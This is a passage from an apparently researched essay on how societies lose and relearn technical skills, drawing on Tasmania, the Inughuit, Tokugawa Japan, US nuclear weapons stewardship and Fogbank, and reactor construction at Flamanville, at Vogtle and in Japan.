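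Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the riskiness of the environment. Only two found that population mattered, and both concerned peoples who produce food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that, among 40 farming and herding groups, the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. Mark Collard is also one of the critics of the theory that population size matters. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies counted the members of each group, when the theory concerns everyone who shares information, including neighbours.

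Experiments have also had conflicting results. Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups built up more skill. But in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over the generations when each designer saw one earlier design, but not when each saw two or four, perhaps because the designers could not keep so many designs in mind.

Tasmania is therefore fair evidence that an isolated people gave up a simple tool, and poor evidence that they forgot a complicated one.

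### Boats that people stopped building

Some Pacific islanders must have lost the ability to build seagoing canoes, because their ancestors could not have reached the islands without them. In the early twentieth century, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found people in the Torres Islands, now part of Vanuatu, relying on bamboo rafts too flimsy to travel beyond the local islands. Their neighbours in the Banks Islands had gone without canoes for a time and had begun building them again by the mid-nineteenth century, though the new ones were cruder. They had not run out of timber. Henrich, who retells these cases, admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to settle why the skill disappeared.

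More is known about the Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of north-western Greenland. By the mid-nineteenth century they had no kayaks, larger skin boats, bows or fish spears, according to Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 10*. They spent the summer on land, eating food they had stored in spring, because they had no boats, and they could not hunt caribou without bows. They had adapted, but their numbers were falling. Explorersweb's *An Inuit Shaman and a Great Migration that Ended in Murder* puts their population at about 140.

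In the 1860s a shaman named Qitdlarssuaq led a small group of families from Baffin Island on a journey of several years to join the Inughuit. The newcomers married into the community and reintroduced the kayak and the bow, which the Inughuit had lost. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, think the loss probably followed an epidemic that suddenly reduced the population, though Nunatsiaq News calls the reasons unknown. The date of the loss is also uncertain, and *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century* (2015) re-examines a kayak found in the region in 1921 that bears on it. If an epidemic was the cause, the skill was lost because the few people who had it died before they could teach anyone, rather than through generations of poor copying.

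Contact with outsiders was not enough to restore the kayak. Ships had visited the Inughuit since 1818, and the interpreter on the first was an Inuk from West Greenland, but the early visits were short. The Inughuit got their kayaks back only when people who built and used them came to live there. British physicists had much the same experience with the TEA laser. Once the migrants had arrived, the Inughuit seem to have relearned the skills easily. The wait did more harm, because it had lasted some generations and they could do nothing to shorten it. A century after the migrants arrived, about 38% of the population could trace some ancestry to them.

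### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

As far as anyone knows, none of these peoples decided to give up a technology because it was dangerous. Japan is the usual example of a society that did. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in very large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American essayist Noel Perrin argued that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, then returned the country to swords by licensing gunsmiths and restricting their orders. Perrin had nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that a people could reject an advanced weapon and still progress in everything else.

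Historians have since found that guns remained numerous in Tokugawa Japan, which had supposedly given them up. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes them as common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Lords kept guns in their armouries, gunnery schools continued to teach, and licensed gunsmiths stayed in business. But large-scale war had stopped, which ended most of the demand for new weapons.

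So the Japanese kept the skill they had but missed further improvements. Their smiths were still making matchlocks in the early nineteenth century, when European armies had been using flintlocks for more than a hundred years. When Western warships became a serious threat, the domain of Saga used a Dutch manual to build a furnace and, after repeated failures, was casting iron cannon by the early 1850s. Other domains bought rifles from abroad. Catching up took years rather than generations, but Japan had to do it under foreign pressure and after signing treaties on unfavourable terms.

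This is closer to Kurzweil's worry about defenders who stand still while others carry on than to forgetting. It is also hard to say how much of the gap the shoguns' restrictions caused. Two centuries of peace would have given gunsmiths little reason to experiment even if anyone had been free to order a gun.

### Kelly's claim that tools do not die

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued that technologies hardly ever go extinct, which is almost the opposite of the strong claim. The radio journalist Robert Krulwich did not believe it. In 2011 he challenged Kelly on the American network NPR and invited the public to find a tool that nobody makes any more. Krulwich failed to find one himself, because people were still making new stone hammers, parts for steam cars, and the farm tools in an 1895 mail-order catalogue.

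Whether Kelly is right depends partly on how narrowly one defines a technology. Nobody today knows the recipe for Greek fire, the liquid that Byzantine sailors sprayed at enemy ships, so that technology is extinct, although other incendiary weapons survive. The survival of the general type is little help to a country that needs one exact product, as American weapons makers found when they had to remake a secret warhead material known as Fogbank.

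Kelly's claim is also about the whole planet, so it can be true even while a particular society is unable to do something it badly needs to do. The kayak was never close to extinction, since Inuit on Baffin Island and elsewhere kept building them, but for several generations the Inughuit could not hunt from one.

How widely a skill survives matters as well as where. An enthusiast who machines a valve for a steam car keeps some knowledge alive, and that workshop would be a good place to start for anyone who wanted to revive steam cars. But a country that wanted to run its railways on steam again would need thousands of drivers, fitters and boiler inspectors, and factories to supply them. Knowledge that survives in a few workshops makes relearning easier, perhaps much easier, but it doesn't give a country the ability to use the technology at scale. It also helps only if the people who have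 it are willing to share it, which a military rival would not be.

### How far this applies to modern societies

Modern societies have writing, which should reduce α, though the laser builders showed that writing doesn't reduce α to zero. Bone tools dwindled in Tasmania over more than 4,000 years, but a ten-year ban is shorter than one generation in Henrich's model of Tasmania, so gradual copying error would barely have begun. The epidemic in Greenland is a closer parallel, because a ban can also remove most of a field's practitioners at once, although they go to other jobs and can in principle be asked to return.

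These cases also concern making and using tools, so they provide very little evidence about keeping a dangerous technology under control. The Inughuit were worse off without kayaks because they needed the food they hunted from them. A society that has banned a hazardous technology is worse off for losing the skill only if it still needs that skill for protection.

Small societies are relevant to modern ones mainly because modern societies consist of many small groups of specialists. N in the formula is the number of people learning a particular skill, and a country of fifty million may have only a few hundred who know how to inspect a certain kind of machine. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* uses a model to suggest that dividing work among specialists lets a society support a more complex culture but also makes that culture easier to lose. The paper applies this to the Norse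 settlement in Greenland, which had several thousand people at most and may have been too small to keep up its specialised trades once contact with other Norse populations dwindled. Vaesen and colleagues point to an opposing effect, which is that specialists get more practice at fewer things.

Specialists can also learn from colleagues elsewhere. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* describes a simulation in which scattered camps kept their complex skills through bad periods as long as they picked up skills from distant camps at least as fast as they lost them. By the same reasoning, engineers in a country that bans a technology could maintain their skills by working abroad or with foreign colleagues, if the ban allows it. Under a worldwide ban, they could learn only from one another and from whatever they had written down.

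## Did nuclear weapons laboratories forget their craft when testing and production stopped?

Nuclear weapons designers are a very small group of specialists. By one insider's count, the United States had about eighty experienced designers at the peak, around 1976, and about fifty good ones in the late 1980s. The country then stopped most of the work they practised on. It ended production of plutonium cores for warheads in 1989 and explosive testing in 1992, and it ordered no new designs. But it kept thousands of warheads, and someone still had to judge whether they were safe and would work. The case therefore fits the argument about lost skill, which requires that a hazard remain after practice stops.

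### The case that the bomb could be uninvented

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense", contrary to the common view that they cannot be. The relevant physics will remain in textbooks, but if designing a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, that knowledge survives only while older designers work alongside younger ones. After a gap of perhaps two generations, they argued, even a country that still had all the drawings would have to reinvent its weapons instead of copying them.

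The evidence, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), starts with Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because engineering jobs that had looked simple turned out to be difficult.

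If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much quicker than the American one. The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb using a detailed description from the spy Klaus Fuchs. Britain tried to copy the same bomb and had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, some of whom helped to write a manual from memory.

| Programme | Start | First test | Worked with veterans of an earlier programme? | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? |
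|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | No | No |

All of the later programmes took longer than the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, had to explain why he wanted as many as seventy people, and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his colleagues had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. The British changed the design along the way and had more than 1,000 staff on weapons work by 1952, not counting industrial workers. Iraq bought much of the modern equipment it wanted from Western companies before the 1991 Gulf War, but its programme still suffered from a shortage of skilled people.

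The dates are limited evidence because every country in the table also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium, usually a far bigger job than the design, and some were in more of a hurry than others. MacKenzie accepts that these histories can't show how long the design alone would take. The first tests abroad also all seem to have succeeded, which is some evidence against the theory that weapon design is so hard to learn at a distance. The newcomers who failed were at Livermore, the second American laboratory, where staff could read Los Alamos's documents but got on badly with the people there. They had deliberately tried something new, though, so their failures are poor evidence about how hard it is to copy an existing design.

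MacKenzie and Spinardi called the thesis qualified because anyone rebuilding a weapon would know from the start that it was possible, which early governments did not, and could hire people with related skills from nuclear power or other industries. They also could not rule out that someone could more quickly build weapons much cruder than those in existing arsenals. The loss of tacit knowledge therefore protects much less against anyone who would settle for less than a modern arsenal.

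### What the designers were afraid of

MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff bear more directly on the ability to judge whether an existing weapon is still safe and reliable. By then designers worked with computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs only approximated an explosion. Test results almost never matched the predictions exactly, and an experienced designer knew which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up. A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

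Designers used much of this judgement for routine decisions. When a component got nicked or scratched in the factory, a designer had to decide whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 requests for such decisions a month for each weapon system.

The designers expected that without tests their successors would be too confident, rather than helpless. Some had seen this happen after 1958, when the United States suspended testing for about three years. Some senior people left, and staff came to rely more on their computer programs. One veteran recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After the moratorium, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated an effect of ageing, a finding that cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

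That episode is the closest thing in the nuclear record to a pause that made experts worse at judging their own technology, but it is hard to interpret. The laboratories had never measured this effect properly, so the pause delayed a discovery rather than making them forget how weapons age. If the veterans remember correctly, staff did lose the habit of doubting a calculation, which is worrying because people who have lost that habit will not notice.

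The fear came up again in 1993, when 22 leading current and retired members of Los Alamos met to discuss its future. One predicted "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially if the designs were their own. The group also heard a suggestion that the country should consider giving up its capability to design and certify weapons if tests ended, and the record contains no dissent. Some apparently preferred having no capability to having one that nobody could check.

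Weapons designers had an interest in saying that they needed tests, but MacKenzie points out that laboratory staff who favoured a test ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. The laboratories' computer specialists did not deny it either, though they might have been expected to defend the programs. Self-interest is therefore probably not why designers said tacit knowledge mattered, though it may explain how strongly some of them said it.

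### Stewardship as a maintenance programme

After the last American test in 1992, the government needed another way to look after its warheads. Spivey (2020), in *The architect of stockpile stewardship*, gives much of the credit for finding one to Victor Reis, who took charge of defence programmes at the Department of Energy in August 1993. The directors of the weapons laboratories had meanwhile held a difficult two-day meeting about testing. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, one of them finally offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests if the laboratories got the same resources as they had received for testing.

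The result was stockpile stewardship, an enormous maintenance programme. Instead of test explosions, the laboratories use computer simulation, experiments with very large lasers and X-ray machines, regular inspection of stored weapons, and refurbishment of ageing ones. The programme gave designers who remembered testing a reason to stay, problems to work on, and younger colleagues to teach.

It was also expensive, with a budget that began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. Some of this pays for work the weapons would need anyway, not for preserving skill. Still, the director's offer implies that maintaining the ability cost roughly as much as using it had. A government may pay that much for its nuclear deterrent, but probably few other restricted technologies would receive such funding.

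Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has answered the uninvention thesis. In his account, knowledge of weapons was always spread over many specialities rather than confined to a few dozen designers. Some of that knowledge has been lost, but stewardship also created expertise that the laboratories had lacked when they were testing, for example in the surveillance of ageing weapons. During the Cold War the military usually replaced warheads before they grew old, so the laboratories had less reason to study ageing. In 2006 the weapons agency announced that the plutonium in most cores would last at least 85 years, up from its earlier assumption of 45 to 60.

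Sims's example matters because ageing was the problem that caught the laboratories unprepared during the earlier moratorium. In the 1990s, a senior figure at Los Alamos wondered whether, twenty years later, its experts would give a reliable answer about a stored weapon whose appearance had changed. They are probably better prepared for that question than their predecessors were. Sims answers the fear of overconfidence less convincingly. Without a nuclear test, there may be no way to discover that a confident judgement about a whole weapon is wrong, so decades without an alarm are only modestly reassuring.

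People who joined the laboratories in the last years of testing are now close to retirement. In a magazine issue about knowledge, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a new approach to teaching weapons work and a research centre that preserves the laboratory's records. The laboratory's theoretical design division has 220 staff, according to IGCC's *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In*. They design, assess and certify weapons, so the figure doesn't show that the old pool of fifty has grown.

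### Fogbank

A maintenance programme preserves only what its managers think they will need. Stewardship kept the designers at work, but the factories had lower priority, and their discontinued products included a secret material called Fogbank. Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had produced it in the 1980s. The production facility closed in the 1990s, and workers dismantled everything except a small pilot plant. In 2000 the government decided it needed Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines.

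GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons plants, "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The agency had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The agency recognised the danger early and planned to open a new production building in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process. The building opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

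GAO put the overrun at $69 million. Solving the production problems cost $22 million and developing a substitute cost $23 million. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant in Texas on stand-by, partly to maintain its technicians' skills. The overrun was about 2% of the agency's estimate that year for the whole W76 refurbishment.

The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts the technical explanation published in a Los Alamos journal. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant made a purer material than the old one. Nobody had recognised that the warhead depended on one of the old impurities. The agency had to change the process to make the new material as impure as the original.

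This loss is stranger than that of a retired expert's unrecorded trick, because the original workers did not know the secret themselves and so could not have passed it on. Some of Collins's physicists similarly copied an awkward metal frame without knowing what it did. Keeping the old staff might not have helped much. Keeping the old plant running would have preserved the impurity, but only until somebody changed a supplier or cleaned up a step.

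In an official statement of August 2009, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it "did not lose the recipe". It admitted that retirements had complicated the work and described the new material as at least as good as the old. The denial is defensible if "knowledge" means a recipe. But the agency could not make usable Fogbank from the recipe it had, and its own schedule had set aside two years for learning how. The auditors were therefore right in the sense that matters to a society restarting a technology.

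The agency had also forgotten how hard Fogbank was to make. In 2000 it considered a cheaper and simpler substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. It had already learned from an earlier warhead refurbishment, which ran about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, that such reasoning is often wrong.

GAO nevertheless put most of the blame on management. The building opened a year late, which almost exactly matched the warhead's delay. The National Nuclear Security Administration also took money away from trials at the pilot plant, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over construction. Some of the poor management resulted from disuse, though. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for thirty years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and prepare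 the equipment.

Both sides of the nuclear policy debate used the Fogbank story. When a newspaper cited the delay as proof that expertise was eroding, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation objected that the evidence did not support such broad conclusions about the weapons complex. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complained that people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building new warheads, when the agency had only needed to give production some emphasis. That is too generous to the agency, which took until 2008 to recertify a process it had decided to restart in 2000. But the agency did recover the ability, without any nuclear test and at a small fraction of the programme's cost.

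### Plutonium cores after Rocky Flats

The plutonium cores have been much harder to bring back. Rocky Flats, a factory near Denver, could make up to 2,000 a year during the Cold War. It had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969, and in June 1989 FBI agents raided it over suspected environmental crimes. Production stopped that year and never restarted, and the company running the plant later pleaded guilty. Decades of practice had taught the workforce to make cores in quantity but had not made the factory safe, so use alone evidently does not produce good safety practice.

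Los Alamos, which had long handled plutonium on a smaller scale, took over the work. It completed its first replacement core for the stockpile in 2007 and made about thirty in all over the next few years, but never more than eleven in one year. The United States could still make cores but had lost the ability to make them in large numbers. The government was shrinking its arsenal and had thousands of old cores in storage, so it was in no hurry for much of the eighteen-year gap, and the gap therefore doesn't show how long relearning took.

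Some of the later trouble was a loss of safety expertise. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted most work in the plutonium building because its precautions against accidental chain reactions were weak, and full operations did not resume for more than three years. Many of the specialists in those precautions had left, though not because of a ban, and the building had been in use the whole time.

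Congress has since called for at least 80 new cores a year by 2030, from Los Alamos and a second plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. In October 2024, Los Alamos finished the first core of the new series to meet the standard required for the stockpile, but the weapons agency has conceded that it will miss the 2030 target. Its highest cost estimate for the Savannah River plant rose from about $11 billion in 2021 to about $25 billion in 2024.

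The figures reported for Los Alamos don't separate the cost of retraining staff from the cost of rebuilding facilities. During the Biden administration, TIME reported that the government had spent about $5 billion on overhauling the laboratory's cramped and ageing facilities. The laboratory was also recruiting across the country and had a record workforce of 17,273, after years in which the government had let the skilled workforce shrink. That total includes staff doing every kind of work, not just plutonium work.

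Buildings and equipment probably account for most of the cost. Even if the government had kept every Rocky Flats machinist on the payroll, it would still have needed a facility that met modern safety rules. Poor management also added to the cost. In early 2023, years after setting the target, the agency still had no complete schedule or cost estimate for reaching it. Lost skill has made the work harder, since almost nobody still working has run a plant at the scale of Rocky Flats, but it explains only part of the cost.

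### Losing the skill on purpose

The designers saw the loss of their craft as a danger, but people who want nuclear disarmament can see it as an opportunity. Mackenzie and Spinardi made that case to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, written for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that letting tacit knowledge fade can help make disarmament hard to reverse. On this view, an arsenal depends on a large system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas about what the weapons mean. Scrapping the warheads leaves much of that system in place, and a government that changed its mind could use it to build more. To make rebuilding harder, a country has to "unmake" the system, which also involves new forms of governance and a different way of talking about nuclear weapons.

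Even a partial loss of skill could be useful. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down. If a government needed years of trial and error to rebuild its arsenal, inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies would have a better chance of noticing before it finished. The delay would help most if the government also had to produce new plutonium or uranium, so control of those materials remains essential.

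Losing these skills would undermine some disarmament proposals, in which states without weapons would still deter one another because each could rebuild in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a warning by Christopher Ford, a former American official, that "it can be terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". If he is right, states could not rely on this deterrence for long, and a country whose skills faded faster than its rival's would be at a disadvantage.

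A disarming country would also need to avoid losing all of its weapons expertise at once. It would need people who could take warheads apart safely and look after the plutonium, and inspectors who could recognise a hidden programme. Ideally it would keep those skills while letting the ability to design and build weapons lapse, but the people who know most about taking a warhead apart are often the ones who know how to build it.

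## What happened to reactor expertise in countries that stopped building or running reactors?

More public evidence exists on civil reactors than on weapons, because auditors, regulators and parliaments publish much of what goes wrong. Countries have stopped different activities. France and the United States went years without starting new reactors but kept running the ones they had. Japan kept crews at reactors they were not allowed to run. Germany and Taiwan closed all of theirs. Building, operating and regulating reactors are largely separate jobs, so each kind of stop took practice away from different people.

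### Flamanville 3

France began building Civaux 2, the last of its older generation of reactors, in 1991. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the next reactor, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, until December 2007. Flamanville 3 was the first French EPR (European Pressurised Reactor), a large new design that French and German companies developed together. The French electricity company EDF expected to finish it in 54 months for about €3.3 billion.

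EDF loaded the first fuel into the Flamanville EPR in May 2024, and the reactor started up twelve years late. *La filière EPR* (2025), by the French state auditors at the Cour des comptes, puts the construction cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, about four times the first estimate. It puts the total, including financing and other costs, at €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, roughly a billion more than EDF's own figure. The reactor first reached full power on 14 December 2025, according to EDF's *Update on the Flamanville EPR* (2025).

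In 2019 EDF asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to explain the delays at Flamanville. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) drew on about seventy interviews and found a general loss of skill across the industry. Specialists had retired, and companies had not maintained skills they weren't using. EDF had become worse at managing large projects, and its design offices issued some specifications that nobody could meet, such as one for the flatness of the foundation slab. A factory at Chalon-Saint-Marcel that makes large reactor components had gone through a long period with too little work. In 2010 the reactor's supplier, Areva, found defects in 80% of the welds attaching fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel. There was also a shortage of qualified welders.

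France ran dozens of reactors throughout this period, but maintaining them and inspecting each one thoroughly every ten years evidently did not keep people good at building new ones.

In the early 2000s EDF had more generating capacity than it needed, but it expected its oldest reactors to start reaching the end of their planned lives around 2020. It chose to build an EPR early, at Flamanville, partly to preserve the industry's skills until then. But much of that skill had already been lost by the time the project started.

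### How much of the delay came from lost skill?

Folz's report gives eight other causes, most of them bad planning or management. When construction started, engineers had barely begun the detailed design, and they later made about 4,500 changes to it. Nobody was in charge of the project full time until 2015. The rules for nuclear pressure equipment had changed in 2005, and EDF, its suppliers and the regulator spent years disagreeing about what the new ones required. The reactor was also bigger than its predecessors, with 1.8 times as much concrete as the previous French model.

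EDF attributed 35% of the cost increase in its contracts to extra quantities and extra work, 38% to mishaps and the problems of building a new design, 15% to delay and 12% to regulation. Lost skill is not a separate category, but it probably contributed to all four. For example, a team that had recently built a reactor might have estimated the concrete better, and would probably have refused to start with so little of the design finished. Nobody can say how much of the €10 billion overrun was due to lost skill.

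Comparing Flamanville with its original schedule exaggerates the damage, because France had not built reactors that fast even when it was building them regularly. The table uses Folz's figures for the other reactors and the auditors' date for Flamanville's fuel.

| Reactor | Construction began | Months from first concrete to fuel loading |
|---|---|---|
| Chooz B1, France | 1984 | 142 |
| Civaux 2, France | 1991 | 98 |
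| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | 197 |
| Taishan 1, China | 2009 | 102 |
| Taishan 2, China | 2010 | 108 |

Chooz B1 is the fairest French comparison, because it was also the first of a new model. Flamanville took 55 months longer, which is a long delay but much less than twelve years. The comparison is still imperfect, because Flamanville's EPR design was more complicated and EDF had so much spare capacity in the 1990s that it was in no hurry to finish Chooz.

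The two reactors at Taishan are also EPRs, and Chinese builders got the first one ready for fuel in about half the time Flamanville took. Folz attributes this partly to China having built reactors steadily for about twenty years, which had given it a large and growing pool of qualified welders. But Taishan also started later, so its builders could learn from mistakes in France and Finland. It had a roomier site, two identical reactors that could share spare parts, and senior managers who were on site from the start and stayed. Even with builders in full practice, Taishan finished about five years late and 60% over budget.

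The French nuclear industry is still relearning how to build reactors. In 2022 the government announced six more reactors of a revised design, but in 2025 auditors judged the industry far from ready to build them. The auditors expect the industry to need about 100,000 more workers by 2033.

### Vogtle

The two new reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, were the first built from scratch in the United States in more than thirty years. *Southern Company's Troubled Vogtle Nuclear Project* (Schlissel, 2022) reports that the owners originally expected to spend just over $14 billion and to have the reactors in service in April 2016 and April 2017. They entered commercial operation in July 2023 and April 2024, according to the investment firm Nucleation Capital. The project's lead construction monitor gives a final cost of $36 billion in Power Magazine's *What Was Learned from Building New Nuclear Reactors?*.

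A US Department of Energy report, quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, says that Vogtle started with "an incomplete design, an immature supply chain, and an untrained work force". The long gap in reactor construction led fairly directly to the untrained work force and partly explains the immature supply chain. Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus* adds that in some periods 40% to 80% of the components that staff tested failed, and that large prefabricated sections arrived late or incomplete.

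Starting construction at Vogtle with an unfinished design was a management decision, much like the one at Flamanville. Westinghouse, the original builder, also went bankrupt during construction. Rod Adams, an industry commentator, argues that a new rule requiring reactors to withstand an aircraft impact played a major part in the delays. Vogtle would probably have been late and over budget even with an experienced workforce, though perhaps not by seven years and $22 billion.

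Vogtle's second reactor suggests how fast builders relearn. The US Department of Energy estimates that it cost 20% less to build than the first. Wright's 80% learning curve predicts the same saving between a first unit and a second, although some of Vogtle's saving may come from sharing a site and a completed design. Tim Echols, one of Georgia's utility regulators, told S&P Global (2024), "We paid the learning curve for all of America". The project trained more than 30,000 workers.

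Whether the rest of America benefits depends on how soon those workers build another plant. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that when Vogtle was finished, no other commercial nuclear plant was under construction in the country and nobody had ordered one. The moderate scenario in *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (2025) assumes that the industry stays relatively inactive for a while after Vogtle. In that scenario, the next two-reactor plant of the same design costs $10,000 per kilowatt of capacity and takes seven years to build, while the third plant after Vogtle costs $6,200 per kilowatt and takes five and a half years. These are projections, but they suggest that most of the cost of relearning falls on the first few projects after a gap.

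Neither country had banned new reactors. The French government turned down EDF's request to build an EPR in 1999, but for most of the gap EDF didn't need the electricity. The two cases therefore show what happens to builders after a long time without work, whatever the reason. A ban that stopped construction for as long would probably do similar damage to construction skills, and it could do more damage if it also closed the running plants where operators and inspectors practise.

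Both countries also resumed building with a reactor design they had never built before, so it is hard to separate the effects of the gap from those of the new design. A country that returned to a design it already knew might do better. But after fifteen or thirty years, the old design may no longer meet the safety rules, so some of the trouble with new designs is a consequence of stopping.

### Bad welds and the people who check them

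Lost construction skill makes people less safe only if faults remain once the reactor is operating. Most worryingly, Folz wrote that the organisations checking the work had also lost skill and, in a few rare cases, professional conscience. Many were so overwhelmed by paperwork that they no longer paid attention to the physical work. Inspectors passed the welds on the brackets for the large crane inside the reactor building, but those welds later turned out to have many defects. Others were late to notice that steel ties were missing from the foundation slab.

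The national regulator refused to accept the faults that mattered most. Between 2013 and 2016, contractors made substandard welds on the main steam pipes. The plant's safety case assumed that these pipes would never break, so EDF had not planned for the consequences of a break. EDF first proposed to prove that eight of the hardest welds to reach were good enough as they were, then proposed to repair them after the reactor had started. The regulator rejected both proposals and in June 2019 told EDF to repair the welds before startup, which added about three years to the schedule.

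Tests in 2014 showed too much carbon in parts of the Flamanville reactor vessel's steel, which can make it brittle. The regulator allowed EDF to use the vessel only after some 1,700 tests and measurements on three similar pieces of steel, and it initially approved the lid only until 2024. EDF eventually decided to replace the lid during a stoppage of nearly a year that began in September 2026, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026).

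Lost skill produced faults that could have made the reactor more dangerous, but regulators required many of them to be fixed before it started, which added delay and cost. A French parliamentary inquiry into the welds, published by the Sénat, concluded that the defects came partly from a loss of industrial skill and called for stronger oversight. France still had an experienced regulator because it had never stopped running reactors. The regulator could be strict because EDF was able to keep paying.

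A country whose inspectors left along with its builders would have much less protection. The French record also includes only faults that somebody found, and the crane brackets show that a weld can pass inspection and still be bad. One worker died in an accident on the site in January 2011, but a single death on a huge building site is almost no evidence for or against lost skill as the cause.

### Japan's operators

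Japan is the best test case for the loss of operating skill. Before the Fukushima accident of March 2011, its 54 working reactors supplied about 30% of its electricity, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Their owners shut some when the accident happened and the rest as each came due for maintenance, and none could restart without passing a new safety assessment. The World Nuclear Association's *Japan* (2026) reports that 15 reactors had restarted by July 2026 and another 18 still needed permission.

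Many of the people who restarted Japan's reactors had never run one. Bloomberg's *Japan's Nuclear Power Revival Threatened by Lack of Workers* cites an early 2024 survey of seven electricity companies by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, which found that between 33% and 58% of plant operators had no experience of running a reactor. At Onagawa, which restarted that October, 51 of the 140 technical staff (36%) had no such experience. Tepco, which owned the wrecked Fukushima plant, said the same of about 60% of the people due to operate units 6 and 7 at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant.

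Onagawa's share is about what ordinary retirement would produce. If people work at a plant for forty years and leave at an even rate, a third of them will be new after thirteen years. The higher figures suggest that some plants also lost people faster than usual. Japan's nuclear workforce as a whole shrank by more than a fifth between 2010 and 2023. Nuclear job fairs attracted almost 2,000 students in 2010 but have attracted only 300 to 400 jobseekers since the accident. The shutdown did not cause all of this decline, because the number of students taking nuclear subjects had been falling since 1993.

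The companies tried to make up for the lost practice. Onagawa's owner trained new staff on simulators, sent them to work in thermal power stations and assigned experienced operators to support them. It still described experience on the job as "incredibly important", because people need first-hand knowledge of a running reactor to notice when something is wrong. Tepco also used simulators, and it sent staff to other nuclear plants.

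The first reactors to restart in Japan were nearly all pressurised-water reactors in the west of the country. The first boiling-water reactors to restart, Onagawa 2 and Shimane 2, did so in late 2024. Until then, nobody in Japan could practise on a working reactor of this type, which was the type used at Fukushima. Toshiba, which helped to build Onagawa 2, has since been sending new recruits there to learn.

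Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had a troubled restart in January 2026 after almost fourteen years idle. Control rods slow the nuclear reaction while they are inside the reactor, so operators pull them out to start it. In a test a few days before the restart, an alarm failed to sound when staff went to remove a second rod. Adnkronos' *TEPCO Restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa No. 6 Reactor* reports that Tepco found a wrong setting and checked all 205 rods for the same mistake, which delayed the restart by a day.

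Tepco started the reactor on 21 January. A few hours later, when operators had withdrawn 52 rods and the chain reaction was under way, another alarm went off, indicating a problem with one of the rods. The operators stopped withdrawing rods, and Tepco shut the reactor down. Replacing a component did not help. Slight changes in the current in one cable had set off the alarm. Tepco changed the alarm's setting and restarted the reactor on 9 February. Commercial operation began in April, about fifty days late, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

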